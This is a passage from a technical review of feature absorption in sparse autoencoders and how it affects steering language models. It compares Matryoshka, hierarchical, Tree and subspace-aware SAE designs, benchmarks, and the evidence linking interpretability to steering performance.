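| The model barely uses this direction at this layer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Projection also removes what other features contribute along the same direction. Subtracting the difference measured on non-absorbed children corrects for this if that contribution is similar in absorbed and non-absorbed children. A third operation would check this by subtracting the same multiple of the decoder direction for every child, equal to the latent's usual activation on non-absorbed children. It should work about equally well in both groups.

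A large $T$ shows that the failure occurs because the latent is inactive, but not why it is inactive. To identify absorption, the experimenter would also remove only the parent's component from the contribution of the latent suspected of absorbing it. If that lowers the margin for dogs about as much as projection does, the "dog" latent was representing the parent concept.

The two groups of child concepts could also differ in ways unrelated to the SAE. For example, common animals are more likely to have their own latents, and the model may have learned more about them. A stronger design would use two SAEs for the same layer, one that has absorbed "animal" for dogs and one that hasn't. Each child concept then serves as its own control, because the prompt and the model's activations are identical and only the SAE differs. Absorption varies with width and L0, so a collection with several SAEs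 per layer, such as Gemma Scope, is a good place to look for such pairs.

None of the three studies compared here includes this test, since none separates the results for absorbed and non-absorbed children. Wu and colleagues added decoder directions in their main experiment, Drechsel and Herbold added and subtracted them, and Wong and colleagues projected them out. The closest evidence is Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short", which confirms that an absorbing latent can carry the parent concept but does not show how much absorption contributes to the gap between latents and dense directions.

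### Which to use

A parent latent and a dense direction are both reasonable candidates for promoting a general concept. The latent's decoder direction may be cleaner if the concept's common children have their own latents. A difference in means is safer if no latent clearly covers the concept, as long as the examples are balanced. If the user wants the model to say a particular word and can compute gradients, an average gradient at a well-chosen layer is probably the strongest option. The fair way to choose is to compare the vectors at several strengths, matched for damage to the model's general predictions, and to record the effect on each child separately.

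For removing a concept, the choice of operation matters more than whether the vector comes from a latent or is a dense direction. Zeroing a latent is safe only after checking that it fires on every child concept. Projecting out the latent's decoder direction doesn't require that check and, as in LangFIR, doesn't require a large labelled dataset. If adding the latent's direction has little effect, projecting it out will probably have little effect too, so a dense direction is preferable.

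Conditional steering needs both a detector and a vector, which can come from different methods. Drechsel and Herbold recommend activation means for detection and gradients for intervention. A user could also detect the concept with a difference in means and add a latent's decoder direction wherever the concept is present. Absorption would then no longer cause the intervention to skip texts about dogs.

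A prompt belongs in the comparison too. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, prompting scored more than three times as high as the difference in means, and it also scored best on translation. But when the model had to read a long English text and answer questions about it in another language, naming the language in the prompt scored 10.8 on average, lower than every steering method, because the model nearly always answered in English.

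## Which training methods keep a general latent, and whether it steers better

A standard SAE can fold "animal" into its "dog" latent without losing any reconstruction quality. Newer designs change the training loss or the structure of the SAE so that doing this raises the loss or no longer lowers it. Most of them show less absorption in spelling tests. Researchers still know little about whether their latents also steer better. They have run a full steering test on only one of the designs discussed here, and that test did not include an ordinary SAE for comparison.

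### How nested losses protect the parent latent

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train the SAE at several sizes at once. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at all these levels:

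$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert\, a - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \,\Big\rVert_2^2$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. SAEs with an L1 penalty also count the penalty at every level.

The earlier two-feature proof shows what this changes. Suppose the inner level contains only the parent latent and the outer level contains both latents. With absorption of degree $\delta$, the full SAE still reconstructs $p + c$ perfectly, but the inner level writes only $(1 - \delta)p$, so its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. The part of the expected loss that depends on $\delta$ is then

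$$P_{11}\,(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta)$$

which is smallest at $\delta = \lambda$. In the toy experiment $\lambda$ was 0.00003, so the best SAE in this family has almost no absorption. Full absorption would save 0.000003 of sparsity penalty and add 0.05 of reconstruction error. In a BatchTopK SAE, absorption would instead free a place among the active latents, so the balance depends on how much another latent could improve the reconstruction in that place.

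Bussmann and colleagues saw the same effect in a toy model with a tree of 20 features. In a standard SAE, parent latents did not fire when their children's latents fired. In the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active, and the decoder directions matched the true features with only small overlaps. The results were similar in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had latents for both names, but its general latent still fired on them.

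The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 65,536 latents, with the inner levels ending at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Reconstruction was slightly worse, but at higher L0 the model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions. Training took about 50 per cent longer.

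The nested loss protects a parent latent from absorption only if the child's latent is in a later level. If "animal" and "dog" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every nested reconstruction includes both, so absorption does not worsen any of them. The most common children are the most likely to share a level with their parent. Drawing new boundaries at random for every batch would reduce this problem. Bussmann and colleagues tried this but preferred fixed boundaries for Gemma because they scored slightly better.

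Bussmann and colleagues ran two tests that zero latents and measure the effect on classifiers, but they did not steer the model's output. In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns from biased data in which, for example, nurses are always women. Zeroing the latents for gender should make it better at recognising the profession. In targeted probe perturbation, zeroing the latents for one class should harm the probe for that class and no other. Matryoshka SAEs beat all six alternative designs on both tests. This is the best evidence that they make removal more precise, although a concept that a classifier can no longer detect may still affect what the model writes.

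### Hedging and the balanced version

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging, in which a latent mixes in features that have no latent of their own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. To remedy this, they multiply the loss of each level by a weight $\beta_m$. Setting all the weights to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all the inner weights to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

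A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the weight affects steering. Let $s$ be the share of the parent's inputs that also contain the child, and suppose the parent latent writes $p + \eta c$ whenever the parent is present. When the child is absent, both levels have a squared error of $\eta^2$, because no latent can subtract the excess. When the child is present, the inner level has an error of $(1 - \eta)^2$, while in the full SAE the child latent supplies what is missing. With a weight of $\beta$ on the inner level and 1 on the outer level, the total error is smallest at

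$$\eta = \frac{\beta s}{\beta + 1 - s}$$

| Inner weight $\beta$ | $\eta$ if 20% of the parent's inputs contain the child | $\eta$ if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka SAE) | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Inner level alone | 0.20 | 0.90 |

With the inner level alone, the latent adds $p + sc$, which is also what a difference in means gives when its examples have the same share of dogs. A Matryoshka SAE has a weaker form of this bias toward dogs.

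For a child present in 20 per cent of the parent's inputs, the steering formulas give:

| SAE | Add $2d_p$ to $p$ | Zero the parent latent on $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully absorbed | $3p$ | $p + c$ |
| Standard Matryoshka | $3p + 0.22c$ | $0.89c$ |
| Balanced, $\beta = 0.25$ | $3p + 0.10c$ | $0.95c$ |
| Ideal result | $3p$ | $c$ |

In this model, Matryoshka training makes removal much better and addition slightly worse. Someone who just adds decoder directions benefits from it only if the ordinary SAE has no usable parent latent, for example because the concept has split.

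Chanin and colleagues tested weights in a toy model with one parent and three children, each present in 15 per cent of the parent's inputs. An inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. They explain this through the encoder, where hedging adds a positive amount of the child and absorption adds a negative amount, so the two can cancel. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged, so there is no such cancellation in the decoder, which improves only because a lower inner weight reduces hedging. By the formula above, the child's component falls from 0.15 with the inner level alone to 0.03.

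Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five levels on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40. Each level's weight was the next larger level's weight times a constant multiplier, and they trained ten SAEs for each multiplier. SAEs with a multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on targeted probe perturbation, splitting and sparse probing, and still had a good absorption score. But spurious correlation removal improved at higher multipliers, and they could not explain why two tests of the same ability disagreed. They did not test steering.

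No single weight suits every concept, partly because $\eta$ in the formula depends on how common each child is. Chanin and colleagues also found cases that one weight could not balance, and they suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Another approach makes a child latent depend on its parent latent. The hierarchical SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* has a top level of general latents, each with a small SAE for more specific concepts. A "dog" latent, for example, might have sublatents for breeds. Each small SAE runs only if its general latent is among the 32 most active, and it contributes one sublatent.

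This removes the sparsity gain that drives absorption, because the sublatent does not use up one of the 32 places and cannot fire when the parent latent is off. The parent latent could still fire very weakly and leave most of the general direction to the sublatent. To discourage this, the loss includes the error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the hierarchical SAE had better reconstruction and less first-letter absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly with width. Another test compared the eight most active latents at the end of an English sentence with those at the end of its translation. For French, an average of 8.4 latents appeared in only one of the two sets for the hierarchical SAE, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE, so general latents seem somewhat less tied to one language. The only evidence on steering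 is a single example, with no score or comparison. Adding a latent for magazines and news sites promotes names such as Forbes, CNN and Reuters, as a parent latent should.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, extend the dependence to several levels. If $f_c$ is a child latent's ordinary activation, its final activation is

$$f_c^* = f_c \cdot \mathbf{1}[f_p^* > 0]$$

so it fires only if its parent latent does. The loss adds up the errors of the nested levels, as in a standard Matryoshka SAE, and training periodically moves child latents that never fire to other parents. Since the inner levels have full weight, the hedging argument should apply here too, though Cao and colleagues did not measure hedging.

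Both designs protect only the parent a latent is attached to. A "dog" latent has one parent in the tree, but the word "dog" falls under both "animal" and "starts with D". If the latent is attached to "animal", the gate does not stop it from absorbing "starts with D". Only the loss on the upper levels could prevent that.

Cao and colleagues also criticise the usual way of finding parent–child pairs in an SAE, which relies on coverage, the share of a child latent's active inputs on which the parent latent also fires. Coverage can suggest false pairs. A latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens covers many others by chance, and a latent for times of day and weekdays covered one for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", but only through very weak activations. Absorption also makes the search miss real pairs, because a fully absorbed "animal" latent has zero coverage of "dog".

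Their additional test trains a probe on the inputs that activate the child latent. With $d_c^*$ as the probe's direction, the score is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

It is low if the parent's decoder direction has little in common with the child concept, even when both latents fire together. A user could run the same check on each child of "animal" before adding the parent's direction.

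On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and clearly less than TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than either. The main weakness of Tree SAEs is that many of their latents never fire. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed best but had more absorption than TopK SAEs. Cao and colleagues did not steer the model with any of these SAEs.

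### Groups of directions and a test on concept families

Some general concepts may not fit a single direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring, which needs at least two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what this means for an ordinary SAE. To reconstruct activations of length $t$ from a $d$-dimensional concept to within an error $\varepsilon$, using only $k < d$ latents at a time, the number of decoder directions must be at least

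$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. For a concept with two dimensions and one active latent, halving the error doubles this minimum. In one Mistral-7B SAE, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to month names. The twelve with the largest contributions supplied only 28 per cent of the activation on those names.

The subspace-aware SAE (SASA) replaces single latents with groups of decoder directions. It keeps only the most active groups, up to a limit, and counts each group once however many of its directions it uses. Merging "animal" and "dog" therefore doesn't reduce the count if they lie in the same group, but one can still absorb the other if they lie in different groups.

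Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each had 24,576 decoder directions, with about 120 active at once (20 groups of six for SASA). Mean first-letter absorption was 11.3 per cent for SASA and 25.3 per cent for BatchTopK. SASA's reconstructions preserved 98.7 per cent of the model's ability to predict text, slightly less than the 99.6 to 99.7 per cent for the other SAEs.

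They also measured absorption in ordinary text for ten concept families, including animals, colours, countries, languages and months, making this one of the few tests close to what people want to steer. Mean absorption was 55.2 per cent for BatchTopK, 46.4 per cent for Matryoshka and 23.9 per cent for SASA. TopK averaged 52.7 per cent, but its rank is unreliable because the figure varied widely between three training runs (a standard deviation of 18 points).

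These family scores suggest, with some reservations, that absorption is at least as common for meanings as for spelling. Related concepts overlap, and a projection score can count that overlap as absorption. The test also scores a whole SASA group as one unit but each ordinary latent separately, so overlap within a group doesn't count against SASA. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, family absorption rose to 43.4 per cent, close to the Matryoshka result, while first-letter absorption rose only to 13.9 per cent. Much of SASA's advantage on families therefore depends on the size of the scored unit. A wide group may really represent the family better, but a fairer comparison would also score sets of six ordinary latents.

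Studies of Matryoshka SAEs conflict. In Dalili and Mahdavi's test, BatchTopK had the lowest rate of complete first-letter absorption among the three ordinary designs, at 21.4 per cent, and the Matryoshka SAE was no better. Bussmann and colleagues found a tenfold reduction on Gemma 2 2B, and Cao and colleagues found a clear reduction at another layer of GPT-2 small. Both of these results were at a lower L0, where absorption is usually worse and there is more room to reduce it. But L0 is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Bussmann and colleagues also trained SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 320 on the same layer and report that the Matryoshka design reduced absorption across a wide range of sparsity levels. The studies also differ in layer, and Bussmann and colleagues used a different model. These differences are a reason to test the latent in question rather than rely on the choice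 of design.

### A benchmark with a known hierarchy

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so absorption scores depend on probes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids the need for probes by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with three levels of children below each root. A child can be present only if its parent is, siblings never occur together, and a child's strength rises with its parent's. Other correlations between features make the data more realistic.

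The SAEs had 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, so hedging was unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used F1 to score each latent as a detector of its closest feature. They also matched latents to features one to one and averaged the cosine similarity between the directions in each pair. The F1 score depends on the encoder, but the average cosine similarity depends only on the decoder, which is the part that matters for steering by addition.

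Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction. Their highest F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained on the same activations. A latent that never fires wrongly but misses about a fifth of the inputs it should fire on would have an F1 of about 0.88, so even the best design may miss enough inputs to matter when the latent is zeroed. The benchmark does not separate errors due to absorption from other errors.

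The two measures can also favour different SAEs, so the SAE with the best detectors may not have the best directions to add. When feature strengths varied more, the directions became more accurate but detection became worse for every design, and ordinary L1 SAEs had the best directions. The benchmark cannot measure steering itself because its artificial activations do not come from a language model.

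### The steering test with subspace groups

Dalili and Mahdavi steered Mistral-7B at layer 8 towards or away from month and weekday names. For each concept, they chose the group whose strength best separated the concept's names from other tokens. They then either added a vector from the group's subspace, multiplied by $\alpha$, or projected the whole subspace out of the activation. The table shows the total probability of all month or weekday names as the next token. They used other groups and random vectors as controls.

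| Concept | Intervention | Unsteered | Chosen group | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Remove | 86.1% | 40.9% | 84.7–86.1% |
| Months | Add, $\alpha = 1$ | 5.6% | 34.6% | 5.6–8.3% |
| Months | Add, $\alpha = 2$ | 5.6% | 78.7% | 5.9–7.2% |
| Weekdays | Remove | 90.0% | 45.2% | 88.1–90.0% |
| Weekdays | Add, $\alpha = 1$ | 5.0% | 52.0% | 5.4–12.0% |
| Weekdays | Add, $\alpha = 2$ | 5.0% | 80.1% | 5.9–11.3% |

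The groups affect the right words, and addition works very well. Removal leaves about half the probability in place, so some information about the concept must remain outside the edited part of the model's activations.

The test does not show that lower absorption helped. Neither operation depends on whether the group is active, so both could work just as well with an absorbed latent. The test also lacks a comparison with a decoder direction from an ordinary SAE, a set of such directions, or a difference in means. The total probability does not measure how evenly the effect spreads over the members. Steering that made "January" almost certain would score as well as steering that raised the probability of all twelve months.

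Removing a subspace has another drawback for general concepts. If the group spans both $p$ ("animal") and $c$ ("dog"), projecting it out turns $p + c$ into $0$, so the edit removes "dog" along with "animal". This may not matter for a group like the months of the year, but it does if the text should keep its specific subject.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

No study has compared absorption scores with steering scores across many SAEs. The closest evidence comes from *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared interpretability with steering in 90 SAEs trained for the study. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, and together they covered three models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. None was a Matryoshka SAE.

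A language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to predict which new texts would activate the latent. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. To test steering, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 latents per SAE, added each latent's decoder direction at six strengths, and scored the answers as in AxBench.

Kendall's $\tau_b$ between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Excluding ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65 per cent of the time. The relation was strongest at an L0 of about 50, with a $\tau_b$ of 0.54, and disappeared or turned slightly negative at an L0 of 520 and above. It also varied by design, from −0.20 for Gated SAEs to 0.42 for JumpReLU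 SAEs, though each of these figures is based on only 18 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most likely next tokens. They ranked latents by the absolute size of this change, tested groups from different parts of the ranking, and kept the best group for each SAE. Steering scores were on average 52.5 per cent higher than with the output score of Arad and colleagues. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero and was sometimes negative.

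The method overview describes the second comparison, which gave that last result, as one between interpretability and the gain from selection. If so, a zero correlation would not rule out a positive correlation between interpretability and final scores, because an SAE that already steers well has less to gain. The selection measure is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat a lower $C_k$ as greater confidence, but with $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while the more confident 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20. Ranking by absolute change avoids the question of sign, but it ignores which words become more likely, so it cannot distinguish an "animal" latent from a "dog" latent.

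Interpretability scores are also a poor measure of absorption. An "animal" latent that doesn't activate on dogs can still score highly if few of the test texts are about dogs, or if its description mentions the exception. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison, SASA had the least absorption but also the lowest interpretability score, 83.2 per cent compared with 86.3 to 88.4 per cent for the other methods. So the weak correlation that Wang and colleagues found does not show how much steering would improve if absorption fell.

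They steered by adding decoder directions, the operation that absorption harms least, and choosing better latents from the same SAEs raised the scores by half. So for addition, choosing the latent well is likely to matter more than switching to an SAE with less absorption. Any benefit from lower absorption should appear mainly in zeroing, low clamps and conditional steering, and only for the children that the ordinary latent misses. An experiment could test this by training an ordinary and a Matryoshka SAE on the same activations and comparing these operations for each child.

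### Retrain, switch or use a dense direction

For a single concept, a dense direction is usually the simplest choice. It needs a balanced set of labelled examples, which takes far less work than training an SAE. An SAE can still help in choosing those examples. Its latents can reveal kinds of animal that the examples leave out, or a property such as writing style that differs between the positive and negative texts. The user can then steer with the dense direction, which does not depend on any latent firing.

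If the user needs latents, for example to intervene only where a concept is present or to edit many concepts with one tool, it is worth trying another released SAE, since several often exist for the same layer. A higher L0 or a smaller width tends to reduce absorption, but a smaller width increases hedging and a higher L0 can make latents fire where they should not. If a Matryoshka SAE is available, its first levels are the best place to look for general latents. The user should compare candidates on each child of the concept, because an SAE with a good average score can still miss one child, such as dogs.

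Retraining makes sense mainly for someone who will zero or gate many general concepts in one model and has found that the released SAEs miss important children. Bussmann and colleagues trained each Gemma SAE on 500 million tokens. Most of the compute may go into producing the activations. Dalili and Mahdavi found that running Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training SASA on its activations, so the extra training time of a nested loss matters little unless the activations are already stored. A balanced Matryoshka SAE with a multiplier near 0.75 is a reasonable starting point, although the evidence for that value comes from one layer of one small model. Subspace groups may be a better fit for families such as months, whose members form a ring.
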